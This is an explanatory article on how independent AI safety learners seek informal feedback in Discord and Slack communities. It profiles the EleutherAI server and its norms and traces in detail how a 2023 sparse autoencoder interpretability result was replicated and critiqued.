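# Discord and Slack communities as informal review for independent AI safety researchers

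## Why independent learners look for feedback in chat communities

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Professionals mostly work in companies, universities or nonprofits, where a supervisor or colleague sees their work before outsiders do. Independent learners study or do this research without a supervisor, employer or university group to review their work. One might be a programmer with free evenings, or someone who has finished an online course and started a first project. Many of them take their questions and results to communities on Discord and Slack, messaging platforms where thousands of strangers can share one space.

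Independent learners look to chat communities for informal review, which means comments on a question, plan or result from people who have no duty to respond and no power to accept or reject the work. Unlike a journal referee, who has agreed to read the paper, someone in a chat community replies because a message caught their attention. Communities seldom publish their chat logs, so most of what outsiders know about informal review comes from people who gave or received it.

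### The comments nobody schedules

In *Enabling more feedback*, a post for the organisation AI Safety Support, Frances Lorenz writes that independent researchers lack "incidental feedback". This is the casual conversation about an idea, a bit of progress or a doubt that happens when people bump into coworkers at lunch or labmates in the office. Some academics lack it too, depending on their lab.

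The substitutes for informal conversation are sharing a draft, writing a blog post, trading messages or booking a video call. Lorenz finds them constrained and intimidating. The researcher also tends to supply context while the other person comments, without either spending twenty minutes on a side idea that turns out to matter. Unless the two talk regularly, they don't build the familiarity that makes informal conversation better.

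Potential reviewers can be reluctant too. Researchers who regularly comment on colleagues' work may still avoid a scheduled session with strangers. It feels like a bigger loss of time, perhaps because they can't tell in advance whether the project is any good. Lorenz made this argument in support of feedback events that AI Safety Support wanted to run, and gave no measurements.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) measured something close to incidental feedback among software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there had to review code before it went live, and their comments were recorded. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building got 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Most of this advantage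 disappeared when everyone went home during the pandemic. By comparing how feedback changed in the two groups, the economists estimate that sitting near teammates raises it by 18.3%. The lost comments were disproportionately those that a machine-learning classifier predicted to be helpful and well reasoned, and new hires and young engineers lost the most feedback.

The engineers were employees, and even at home they had colleagues who were obliged to look at their code. Independent learners have no such colleagues, so the retailer's figures probably understate the gap they face. Chat may not close it. The engineers could ask for reviews on Slack, but many preferred to ask in person, and digital tools did not make up for the distance when the offices closed.

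One reason people without an office use chat communities is that friends are too kind. In *Research without permission*, a newcomer with no formal credentials in the field describes posting essays on "relational alignment" to a personal newsletter. Regular readers were encouraging but never challenged a premise, and the writer could not tell whether the ideas made sense. When the writer posted them in AI communities, including Discord and Slack channels, strangers raised thoughtful, specific objections. The writer valued this because strangers "had no reason to protect me". The account is a good explanation of why outside criticism is attractive, but it is less useful for judging whether the criticism was right, since the writer does not describe any of the objections or what changed because of them.

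Another reason is the shortage of mentors. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* is by an independent researcher whose first AI security paper had just been accepted to a workshop at the ACNS 2026 conference. The researcher had roughly a dozen friends who had taken courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online. Very few had gone on to publish peer-reviewed technical work. Many had applied to competitive fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, and none had got in. The researcher's first piece of advice is not to work alone. Large language models (LLMs) can reinforce a flawed premise and waste a lot of time, as the researcher found out firsthand. The researcher roughly estimates that explaining the work to an invested collaborator gives about 80% of the calibration a mentor would. A dozen friends are a small and unrepresentative sample, but Lorenz describes the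 same complaint.

### How Discord and Slack are organised

A community's space is called a server on Discord and a workspace on Slack. Members divide it into channels by subject, such as introductions, new papers, or help with code. Busy channels are hard to follow because several conversations run at once, so both platforms have threads, which keep the replies to a single message together. A discussion of someone's graph can then go on for days without interrupting everyone else.

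Only the sender and recipient can see a direct message. Slack also has group direct messages for up to nine people. Discord's voice channels are perhaps the nearest thing on either platform to a shared office, because members can see who is in one and join without calling first.

A newcomer needs an invitation to join a community. Open communities publish a link that lets anyone in, while closed ones decide whom to invite. Every member can read and join public channels, but administrators can restrict private channels to certain people. A newcomer to an open community may therefore still not see where its experienced members talk.

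Asking for feedback in a public channel is less awkward than asking by email, where one person has to answer or refuse. A message in a channel obliges no one to reply, which makes it easier to send but also easier to ignore. Slack's free plan keeps messages for one year by default, so a careful explanation written two years ago may no longer be there for the next person with the same problem.

### Four requests and what they cost the helper

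Requests for feedback of similar length can take very different amounts of work to answer. A chat reply is a short response based on the message itself, usually written without opening the code, data or full text. A close reading goes through the full write-up, and where possible the code and data, to check whether the claims follow. Much of the disappointment in these communities probably comes from people who want a close reading and get a chat reply.

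The easiest thing to ask for is an answer to a technical question, such as why a program runs out of memory when it loads a model. A helper who has met the error before needs only a minute or two, and the learner can immediately test the fix. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studied this sort of help in eight open-source software communities on Gitter, another chat platform. Across 173,278 conversations, the first reply took 220 seconds on average, and 80% of first replies came within 343 seconds. The longest recorded wait was only 21 minutes, which suggests that the software used to sort messages into conversations missed replies that came the next morning.

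Of 749 conversations that the researchers sorted by hand, 24% were questions that nobody answered. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers found these conversations by picking messages at random and tracing the exchange around each one, which favours long exchanges over single ignored messages. The messages date from November 2020 or earlier, before people routinely took such questions to an LLM. Most of the conversations were about how to use the software or what had gone wrong with it. The researchers classed only 5.87% as review, so the quick replies are poor evidence of how a community treats someone who wants their work judged.

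A message that asks others to judge a piece of work is a request for review, and it takes more effort to answer. When the work is still only an idea and the learner wants to know whether to pursue it, the helper needs knowledge more than time. Someone who knows the literature can point to an earlier attempt in two sentences, but the learner may not be able to tell that answer from a guess by someone who doesn't. AISafety.info's *What should I do with my machine learning research idea for AI alignment?*, an answer from a team of specialists and volunteers, advises learners to search for earlier discussion of the idea first, and only then to share it with trusted people or on the AI Alignment Slack. It also advises them to use their own judgement about which feedback is accurate, which is hard for a beginner. That judgement matters because pursuing an idea can take months; the workshop paper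 in *The leaky AI safety pipeline* took eight months of work after two weeks of deciding whether the idea was possible.

Results are harder to check from a message. Suppose a learner reports that switching off one part of a neural network removes a single skill and leaves the others intact. A helper can look at the graph and ask whether switching off a random part of the same size has the same effect. That takes five minutes and is sometimes enough to refute the claim. But if the learner's code switches off the wrong part, somebody has to read the code, and possibly rerun it, to find the error.

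The average program that Emanuel and colleagues studied at the retailer added 346 lines of code across seven files and drew 6.5 comments averaging 16 words each. Those comments are no longer than chat replies, but most of the work was in reading the code first. That work is reflected in the reviewers' own output, since the experienced engineers, who gave the most feedback, wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. The retailer absorbed that loss, whereas in a chat community it falls on the volunteer who does the review.

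Close reading of a whole write-up takes even more time, because the helper has to follow the argument as well as the code and then explain where it fails. This can easily take hours for a paper. AISafety.info suggests "feedback swaps", in which two people working on similar topics each take time to understand the other's research. Another option is to submit the work to a workshop or conference, where reviewers are assigned to read it. The researcher behind the workshop paper calls peer review "basically free mentorship" and says such detailed technical feedback is very hard to find elsewhere.

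The same researcher had given the accepted paper a 70% chance of rejection. An earlier economics paper, which the researcher had given a 65% chance of acceptance, was rejected. The researcher takes both outcomes as proof of bad calibration, but that is too strong, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Still, the two decisions gave the researcher more feedback from readers than they had before.

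These burdens are not shared evenly. In four of the eight communities that Shi and colleagues studied, at least three-quarters of participants only started conversations and never replied to anyone else's. If AI safety communities are similar, a fairly small group answers the technical questions, and only some of that group can check a result or read a paper closely.

### Which communities exist, and who can join

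The fullest public list is *Communities*, a page on AISafety.com by Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds and maintains websites and other shared tools for the field with volunteers' help. The 30 March 2026 version includes university clubs, coworking spaces, forums and Telegram groups. Among the entries with no local chapter, roughly thirty are Discord servers and about ten are Slack workspaces. Many of these are for activism, careers or the audience of a YouTube channel. The table shows some that are relevant to research or that illustrate how entry and activity vary.

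| Community | Platform | Entry | Activity rating | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | Slack | No limit stated | Very active | AI safety in general, with channels for fields and local groups |
| EleutherAI | Discord | No limit stated | Very active | Open-source AI research, with a strong focus on alignment |
| Mech Interp Discord | Discord | No limit stated | Very active | Joint projects, check-ins and reading groups |
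| Alignment Jams | Discord | No limit stated | Very active | People taking part in Apart Research's hackathons |
| Alignment Foundations Discord | Discord | No limit stated | Active | Technical topics, with a channel for mathematics questions |
| Aether | Discord | No limit stated | Active | Safety of LLM agents |
| BlueDot Impact Community | Slack | Invitation only | Very active | Participants and facilitators of BlueDot's courses |
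| Cyborgism | Discord | Invitation only | Active | Using AI with a human in the loop to speed up alignment research |
| Alignment Ecosystem Slack | Slack | Invitation only | Inactive | People building up the field |
| Shard Theory of Human Values | Discord | No limit stated | Inactive | One theory of how human values form |

"Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The AI Alignment Slack is the most obvious place to start for a newcomer with no speciality yet. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the home page of AISafety.com, promotes it as the largest real-time community, with "thousands of AI safety folks".

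The table marks three of the listed chat communities as invitation-only. The rest are presumably open, though few are explicitly listed that way, and being able to join a community doesn't guarantee access to its private channels.

The directory assigns each community one of four activity ratings: very active, active, semi-active or inactive. Alignment Ecosystem Development does not explain how the levels differ, whether they count messages or members, or how often anyone checks them. It rates its own Discord server "active". The ratings also don't measure the quality of feedback. The server for viewers of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that often covers AI safety, is rated "very active", while the server run by Aether, a group that studies whether people can monitor an AI system by reading its written reasoning, is rated "active". A learner with a half-finished experiment on that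 kind of monitoring should probably still try Aether first.

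## The EleutherAI Discord: open research with newcomers asked to watch first

EleutherAI is a research group that builds and studies open-source AI models, and since July 2020 it has done most of its work on a public Discord server. According to its retrospective on its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), the group began with a half-joking exchange on someone else's server. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, an LLM that outsiders could use only with the company's permission. A few hobbyists with free access to Google's AI chips wanted to see how far they could get in building a copy. They set up a server called LibreAI, which they soon renamed EleutherAI.

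Phang, Bradley and three colleagues (2022), who all belonged to the group, recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from outside machine learning. In less than two years EleutherAI released the Pile, a huge collection of text for training language models, and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest publicly available English language model when it came out.

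AI safety was a side interest at first. Members discussed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mainly in one channel. The discussion later expanded into a group of channels, with reading groups for newer members, according to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*. Someone curious about alignment could follow an argument about it in one channel and watch people train a language model in another.

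In the spring of 2022 the server went quiet. Several leaders had left for companies such as OpenAI or to found Conjecture, an alignment start-up, and many who stayed were busy with projects based elsewhere. Others then left because they wanted to be where the activity was. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI admits that members sometimes wondered if the group was finished. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became its director, decided the group was too chaotic. It was also teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work unpaid.

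Biderman's remedy was to restart research on the server. She opened a channel for her own project, persuaded two colleagues to run theirs in public, and helped contributors find part-time funding. She reasoned that people came to talk because researchers were working there. If she was right, a server won't keep getting good comments for long after its experienced members take their projects elsewhere.

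The revival worked, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute. EleutherAI explained that few people could keep doing research on top of a 40-hour job, and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. It promised to keep the server open. By late 2026 the institute had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. EleutherAI says there is still little distinction on the server between staff and the others.

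### Who sees a project at each stage

By default, people at EleutherAI discuss their projects in channels that any member can read. Phang and colleagues mention only a few private channels, for administration and moderation. Anyone can join the server without applying, and people count as members if they say they are.

Other open AI groups of the time worked less publicly. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteers that built the language model BLOOM, used an invitation-only Slack. LAION, which published image datasets, had a public Discord server but did a substantial part of its research on a second, private one.

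An EleutherAI project usually starts with a conversation about a new paper or a question left over from earlier work. At this stage an outsider can get a reply from anyone reading the chat. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a representative of the group says that experts regularly join in and answer questions, including developers from companies that publish little. In the early years, EleutherAI told newcomers that core contributors' usernames appeared in purple or green, which must have helped them judge whose answers to trust. At this stage, though, the experts can judge only the idea, because no one has done any work yet.

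The next step is a first experiment, which one person often runs alone. Phang and colleagues describe no check at this stage. A mistake in the code can go unnoticed for the whole experiment unless the person posts enough detail for somebody to spot it. Many independent learners are probably at this stage when they look for feedback.

If the results attract interest, the person recruits volunteers. These volunteers are the first people with a strong reason to read the code, since they are about to build on it, and they may well find errors that a casual reader would miss. They also want the project to succeed, so they are more colleagues than independent reviewers.

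Once a project has a clear scope, its members can ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers. Somebody presumably decides whether the project deserves it, and that decision would be the closest thing to a formal judgement in the whole process. Phang and colleagues don't explain who decides or by what criteria.

The project may also get its own channel, which other members read as an informal newsletter. Some of them offer to help with a fault, share expertise or find resources. EleutherAI announces the finished project to the whole server if the group had a significant part in it. The announcement reaches the largest audience, but at the stage when the experiment is hardest to change.

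Readers of a project channel depend on what the team posts, and a score posted without its scoring method can easily mislead them. After testing GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI reported that results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, varied enormously with the scoring method. One method compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters "a" to "d", and another compares the probabilities of the full answers. Switching from letters to full answers raised scores about as much as using a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) instead of 6.7 billion.

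The Tuned Lens, a method for turning a language model's intermediate computations into predictions of the next word, is a good example of how an outsider's work can get attention. Biderman and two others worked on it in early 2022, but the project stalled because one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose, who had heard from a friend about research in one of the server's interpretability channels, took over the unfinished method, and her work grew into a collection of projects. Soon nearly a dozen people were writing papers on this and related topics, and the original channel became so crowded that EleutherAI added a new section to the server. Belrose says she could not have done the work without the group's computers and volunteers.

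She had an advantage over most strangers because the organisers already wanted somebody to finish the project. A learner who arrives with an unrelated experiment has to interest them in it first.

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open LLM projects, usually for between half an hour and an hour. EleutherAI's representative told them that the core team makes the final decisions about the group's two big software libraries, one for training language models and one for testing them. It does so because dozens of organisations or developers depend on the training library and thousands on the testing library. Outsiders rarely contribute code to the training library because doing so takes so much expertise, and those who do mostly use the library in their jobs.

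Elsewhere on the server, members organise projects for themselves. When someone suggests a project that the staff like but have no time to run, the staff ask that person, who may be a learner looking for a supervisor, to lead it.

The interviewers were outsiders, but their account of EleutherAI comes from one of its own people. They acknowledge that they spoke only to developers and missed the views of users and contributors. Their study can't show what happened to people who posted a result and got no answer.

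### What working in public gave the group, and what it cost

The most convincing benefit Phang and colleagues describe is the written record. Members rarely use voice or video calls, so people on opposite sides of the world can take part in the same discussion. Newcomers can search old messages to learn how a project reached its current state and why its members abandoned an earlier approach.

The authors also think that Discord's association with gaming keeps the conversation lighthearted, which makes researchers more willing to share half-tested guesses and experiments that didn't work. Papers often leave out these negative results, so someone who finds one in a channel may avoid weeks of repeating the experiment.

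Their most attractive claim for a beginner is that people with little computer science background and no research experience became core contributors or project leaders "within a matter of weeks". They call this anecdotal, and they don't report how many people did so or how many others came with the same hopes and left.

Some members' stories make it plausible that newcomers can start contributing quickly. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started out reading without posting. About five months later, he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, written papers and taken on the website. But EleutherAI collected these stories for its first anniversary, so they came from people who had stayed.

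Phang and colleagues also argue that public projects have quality control built in, citing the open-source saying that with enough eyes on the code, every bug is easy to find. EleutherAI's own history gives some reason to doubt that enough people will look. In late 2021 the team left the live record of GPT-NeoX-20B's training open without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as the team could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom everyone ignored. Other users rediscovered the record more than a week later.

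Then, when EleutherAI announced the finished model, a bug in the code that merged the model's parts led it to report wrongly that a smaller model did better on standard tests. EleutherAI found the bug itself and used correct figures in its paper, but people kept asking about the disappointing performance. The mistake reached the announcement even though this was one of the group's most closely followed projects, and a beginner's experiment would have far fewer readers to catch an error.

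The authors acknowledge that volunteers lose enthusiasm, deliver late or never deliver what they promised. This slows a project down and presumably hurts the feedback too, because the person who leaves may be the only one besides the code's author who had read it.

A second drawback is that anyone can take an idea from a public channel and publish it without credit. Companies and rich academic labs can also run experiments faster than volunteers can. EleutherAI has cited its own tweets and described smaller findings on its blog to put its work on record. Phang and colleagues concede that this is not always enough but consider the loss acceptable.

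A group that had produced 28 papers in the previous 18 months, by its own count, can accept the loss more easily than an independent learner, who may have only one result and need the credit for it when applying for a job or fellowship. Still, people are probably much more likely to ignore a beginner's half-finished project than to steal it.

Some discussion perhaps shouldn't be public, because research on powerful AI can also help people misuse it. EleutherAI weighs the risks before it releases a major model, but Phang and colleagues say it can't examine every conversation in the same way, so it relies on members to be careful. The group later promised to check that new projects, even those meant to improve understanding of alignment, would not on balance increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. That promise applies only to the group's choice of projects, so members still use their own judgement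 in everyday chat.

Belrose strongly disagrees with the many people in alignment who believe that open models and open publication speed up dangerous AI or put it in the wrong hands, and she values EleutherAI for its transparency. For a learner, whether to share work openly depends a lot on the project. A negative result about a small model is unlikely to help anyone do harm, but a new way of removing a model's safeguards might, so it would be sensible to ask one trusted person about it before posting it to thousands.

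### Watching before posting

EleutherAI's Discord server is for researchers and research-level discussion, and EleutherAI now asks people who are interested in learning about AI research to "primarily observe". According to the *Eleuther FAQ*, beginners are welcome to lurk but should learn the basics elsewhere. The #communities channel links to friendlier servers.

The FAQ also describes how to start participating. Newcomers should read the rules, which EleutherAI keeps inside the server, and find out who is working on what. Then they can introduce themselves or send a direct message to the leader of a project that interests them.

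This norm is older than the institute. In an FAQ from the days of GPT-Neo, its first attempt to replicate GPT-3, the group already described the server as a place for research, not education. Beginners could lurk and talk about subjects they knew, but not ask basic questions. In *About Us*, an early description of the group, EleutherAI also welcomed "contributors of all backgrounds". The two positions were largely compatible, because the group didn't care much about credentials but wanted people to contribute something useful.

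Not every AI community sets the same limits on newcomers. Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, had a Discord community that ranged from assistant professors to high school students. Its representative told Linåker and colleagues that there was no room for being judgemental when someone didn't know something. A beginner would find it easier to ask a question there, but might not find anyone to read their code.

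EleutherAI's norm is probably stricter largely because its server is so big. When Biderman, posting as StellaAthena, announced the non-profit on Reddit in 2023, one commenter found the server "intimidatingly huge", with more than 20,000 members and 3,000 online. The commenter wanted to do language research before applying to graduate school and asked if working with the group was feasible. Hallahan replied that it was, because most communication was text that people could answer when their schedules allowed.

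EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* now reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers. EleutherAI doesn't define "active", and the two sets of figures are more than three years apart, so they can't show what share of members talk. A large silent majority would not be unusual, though. SpeakLeash, a Polish language-model project, had about 3,500 passive Discord members and 100 active ones when Linåker and colleagues studied it.

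So many would-be contributors arrived without research experience that EleutherAI's fifteen staff members and dozen regular volunteers could not teach them all and still do much research. EleutherAI eventually responded by starting a separate summer programme in 2025.

Newcomers who lurk can see which objections experienced researchers raise first, what those researchers do when an experiment fails, and how sure they are before they call something a result. Newcomers can also find out whether the subject is worth years of effort. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the group in August 2020, lurked at first, and began to take AI safety seriously because of the discussions there. By 2023 Purohit was the institute's head of engineering.

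Lurkers get no feedback on their own work. Jason Phang, then a doctoral student, called the server a replacement for water-cooler conversation, a place to try out silly ideas. This is very close to the incidental feedback that Lorenz thinks independent researchers miss, but Phang got it by talking. A lurker only reads other people's feedback and has to guess which parts apply. If the lurker has misread a graph or compared a result with the wrong baseline, nobody can point out the mistake because nobody else has seen the work.

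The request to observe also leaves people to decide whether they are learners or researchers, and someone who has just finished a first independent experiment is both. Cautious people may keep good questions to themselves while overconfident ones post anyway. Neither EleutherAI's FAQ nor its description of the server gives examples of what a newcomer may post, and adding some could reduce this problem.

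Those who did get involved often had a skill that a project needed. Janko Prester could write JavaScript, which the machine-learning engineers hated but couldn't avoid. Wes Brown knew about high-performance networks and helped with the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B. Another commenter in the Reddit discussion gave similar advice, suggesting that newcomers look at the projects and ideas pinned in the channels, then lead one or follow someone who is leading. A shared project should bring feedback almost automatically, since one person's mistake causes trouble for everyone else.

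Asking newcomers to watch first suits a learner who is willing to put their own idea aside for a while. It is much less helpful to someone with a finished write-up who needs one knowledgeable person to read it closely. A direct message to a project leader may find that person, but then no one else on the server can learn from the answer or correct it.

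## Sparse autoencoders in a public channel: how one result was checked

In 2023 a small group on EleutherAI's server tried to break an LLM's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs began by repeating another team's experiment. They later wrote a paper with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the original experiment. Grants supported Riggs and Huben, and Cunningham was in the MATS programme, so they had more help than most independent learners.

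The project is easier to follow than most because the group published unfinished results, the code, and the names of commenters. However, they don't quote the chat, and they seldom explain what they changed because of a particular commenter.

### How the method works

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. The group did many of its experiments on Pythia-70M, a small EleutherAI model. In this model, the list passed from one layer to the next, called the residual stream, has 512 numbers for each token.

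A single number is often high for several unrelated things, so it doesn't have one meaning, such as "this is a legal term". One possible explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (separate properties of the text) than it has numbers by giving each feature its own combination of many numbers, called a direction. This can work because only a few features are active at once, as Sharkey and two colleagues explain in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

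A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations, x, works out how strongly each feature is present, and rebuilds the list from those strengths:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is one feature's direction, stored as a row of the matrix M, and each c is that feature's strength. The numbers in b shift the strengths up or down, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero, which switches the feature off. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained the autoencoder to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

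L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the copy is from the original. The sparsity term, α‖c‖₁, adds up the strengths and multiplies the sum by α, so the loss is lower when only a few features are active. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse copy. An autoencoder could lower the sparsity term without using fewer features by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, so the team fixed the length of every direction.

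*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Riggs, gives the example of an autoencoder that rebuilt the activations at the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w" mainly from two features. One, with strength 4, stood for the letter "w", and the other, with strength 7, stood for the word "Let" followed by a variable.

The loss doesn't guarantee that a direction will mean anything to a person. To measure how interpretable the features were, the team used an automated test from OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 five fragments of web text in which a feature was very active, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature was on each token in five other fragments where it was very active and five random ones. The feature's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual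 activity, and a perfect score was 1.

Few features came close to that. The first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title therefore meant that the features were clearly more interpretable than the alternatives, though still far from fully understood.

### Repeating the earlier experiments

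Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had developed the approach at Conjecture. It worked on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer, but worked less well on real language models. Outsiders couldn't run the code because it was proprietary. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, Cunningham and Riggs reported reproducing the results on simulated data, and they released their own code. Trenton Bricken, at the AI company Anthropic, and the researcher Adam Shai had also reproduced those results.

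That is a stronger check than most beginners' results get, although simulated data was the easy case. Cunningham and Riggs also published a list of planned next steps, including a comparison with individual neurons, so readers could point out missing tests before the two spent time or money on the plan.

About two weeks later, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they reproduced the Conjecture team's main results on a tiny language model of their own. They also explained why the earlier results had shown diagonal lines in charts of dictionary size against α. A diagram by Huben showed that the lines followed a constant ratio between the two settings. The code divided the sparsity term by the dictionary size, so a dictionary twice as large needed an α twice as large to get the same penalty. Once Cunningham and Riggs removed the division, the diagonals disappeared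 and one value of α worked for many sizes.

Anyone could have noticed the diagonals in the charts, but explaining them required knowing how the code calculated the loss. Cunningham and Riggs thanked Huben for extensive comments on the draft, and thanked Huben, Sharkey and Braun for comments during the work. They invited readers to follow the research in a thread on EleutherAI's server, but they did not credit the thread with finding the artefact.

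That June, Huben also wrote a newsletter post explaining the Conjecture report, and later became a co-author of the paper. This was probably good for the paper, but it meant that one of its closest outside readers was now part of the team.

The next step was to score the features automatically, at about 20 cents in tokens per query. Cunningham and Riggs asked for a few thousand dollars. Comments could improve the experiment, but it also needed funding, and OpenAI eventually supplied the credits.

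### Two attempts to be harder on the results

Riggs meanwhile checked whether one feature's apparent meaning was real. It seemed to detect the dollar sign that marks a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The strongest examples fitted that interpretation, but Riggs worried that they might be misleading and also looked at weaker ones. The feature was slightly active on "$ 100 billion tariff", so perhaps it detected money too.

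To check the mathematical interpretation, Riggs put each token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $" and measured the change in the feature's activity. The tokens that reduced it most were related to money, which supported the interpretation. But when Riggs ran single tokens through the model by themselves, most of those that strongly activated the feature did not fit the interpretation.

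Riggs thanked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, for pushing for a more exact and rigorous understanding of this feature, and EleutherAI for hosting the group's discussions. Riggs doesn't say which tests came from Nanda's advice or whether Nanda gave it on the server.

The title's claim of "600+" features had weaker support than the dollar sign feature. Riggs spent about two minutes on each of the top 70 features. The full count seems to rest mainly on how many features appeared almost identically in two separately trained dictionaries. This overlap makes an accidental error less likely, but both dictionaries could still contain the same mistake.

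In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, Cunningham compared learned features with individual neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The learned features scored highest in one of the model's internal layers of neurons. But the autoencoder had also learned a threshold for each feature that cut out weak activity. The other directions had no such threshold, and perhaps any direction would look cleaner with one. Cunningham removed the thresholds, and the learned features still scored highest. Adding similar thresholds to random directions made no noticeable difference.

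The residual stream results were disappointing because the learned features did no better than the individual numbers. Cunningham then scored the high-activity and random fragments separately. The learned features did better on each set, but not on the two combined. Some individual numbers stayed high throughout a passage full of figures, so a description such as "numeric values" could distinguish that passage from a random one, even though it could not predict any of the changes within the passage.

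This explanation is convincing because it accounts for all three scores. Sharkey and another researcher, Chris Mathwin, commented on the draft, but Cunningham doesn't say that either of them spotted the problem. The team still used the combined score for the paper's main comparison and put the random-only scores in an appendix. The learned features scored higher on those too, especially in the early layers.

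### The paper and its readers

In the paper, the team extended the scoring to every layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, with 150 features from each method. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder had little advantage over any of the alternatives.

The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The researchers ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on altered versions of such sentences and looked for the smallest set of features they could restore from the original sentence to bring back the original behaviour. Very few features were enough to restore most of it, and they did so more precisely than PCA's directions. But the match was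 never perfect, because the autoencoder introduced errors when it reconstructed the activations.

Case studies gave more intuitive results. One feature activated on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

The paper reported that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40, which meant the copy was missing information the model used. In the forum post that announced the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the team answered "No" to its own question of whether it had found all the features.

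In the acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank eight people for discussing the design of experiments, including five members of the OpenAI team behind the scoring method and Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability. They also thank six people, including Biderman, for feedback on earlier versions of the paper. Only William Saunders of OpenAI is in both groups.

The distinction matters because discussing an experiment beforehand can prevent a bad comparison. Draft readers can still object to the conclusions, but by then a missing experiment may be hard to add. It is unclear from the acknowledgements who opened the code, what anyone criticised or how many of the comments came through Discord. Still, six readers is far more than a newcomer can usually expect, and two of them, Saunders and Leo Gao, had helped invent the paper's main measure.

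Even with these readers, the literature review had a large gap. A commenter called Scott wrote under the announcement that the paper seemed to have no related-work section, and that most of the introduction's citations were to other AI safety teams. Scott listed seven papers on sparsity from the wider machine-learning literature. One of the authors replied that they had searched for ways to decompose a model's activations, but had paid little attention to work on training models to be interpretable from the start. The author had seen almost none of the seven papers, admitted to "a big hole in my knowledge" and promised to add more background.

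Scott needed to know the literature but did not have to run any code. The exchange also suggests that if everyone in a specialist community reads work from the same research teams, they may all miss the same papers.

Another commenter asked if the team had tried ICA, then realised that it was in the paper. The question was still useful because it led the author to explain that the ICA comparison had used 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders, as the team could not find a version of the ICA software that ran on its GPUs. ICA might have done better with more data, and the author offered to look at the results if somebody built a faster version.

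The paper later appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. By the time referees reviewed it, its main method had been through two rounds of replication and several public drafts.

### A channel of its own, and a question of credit

Cunningham had opened the project's thread in June 2023 in a channel for community research projects. As more people became interested, the work got its own channel. The announcement invited researchers who wanted to apply sparse autoencoders to join the discussion in #unsupervised-interp or message Riggs.

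Riggs and Ewart repeated the invitation in a list of open problems, which gave newcomers something specific to work on. One reader asked if the group would release its trained autoencoders, suggested several technical improvements, and promised to get in touch on Discord. The group could attract such helpers because it had working code and more ideas than time to test them.

It was less clear who deserved credit for the paper. In a later public discussion, Biderman mentioned that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. She listed the autoencoder paper among the work she and Belrose had discussed with the funder. Another participant was surprised that she claimed it for EleutherAI. They had thought people at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did most of the work and EleutherAI only provided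 computing power.

Biderman answered that the work had moved to EleutherAI's server in June. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, an option it offers to volunteers on any project it organises. More than half a dozen people were already working on follow-up papers. The other participant accepted that it was reasonable to mention the paper.

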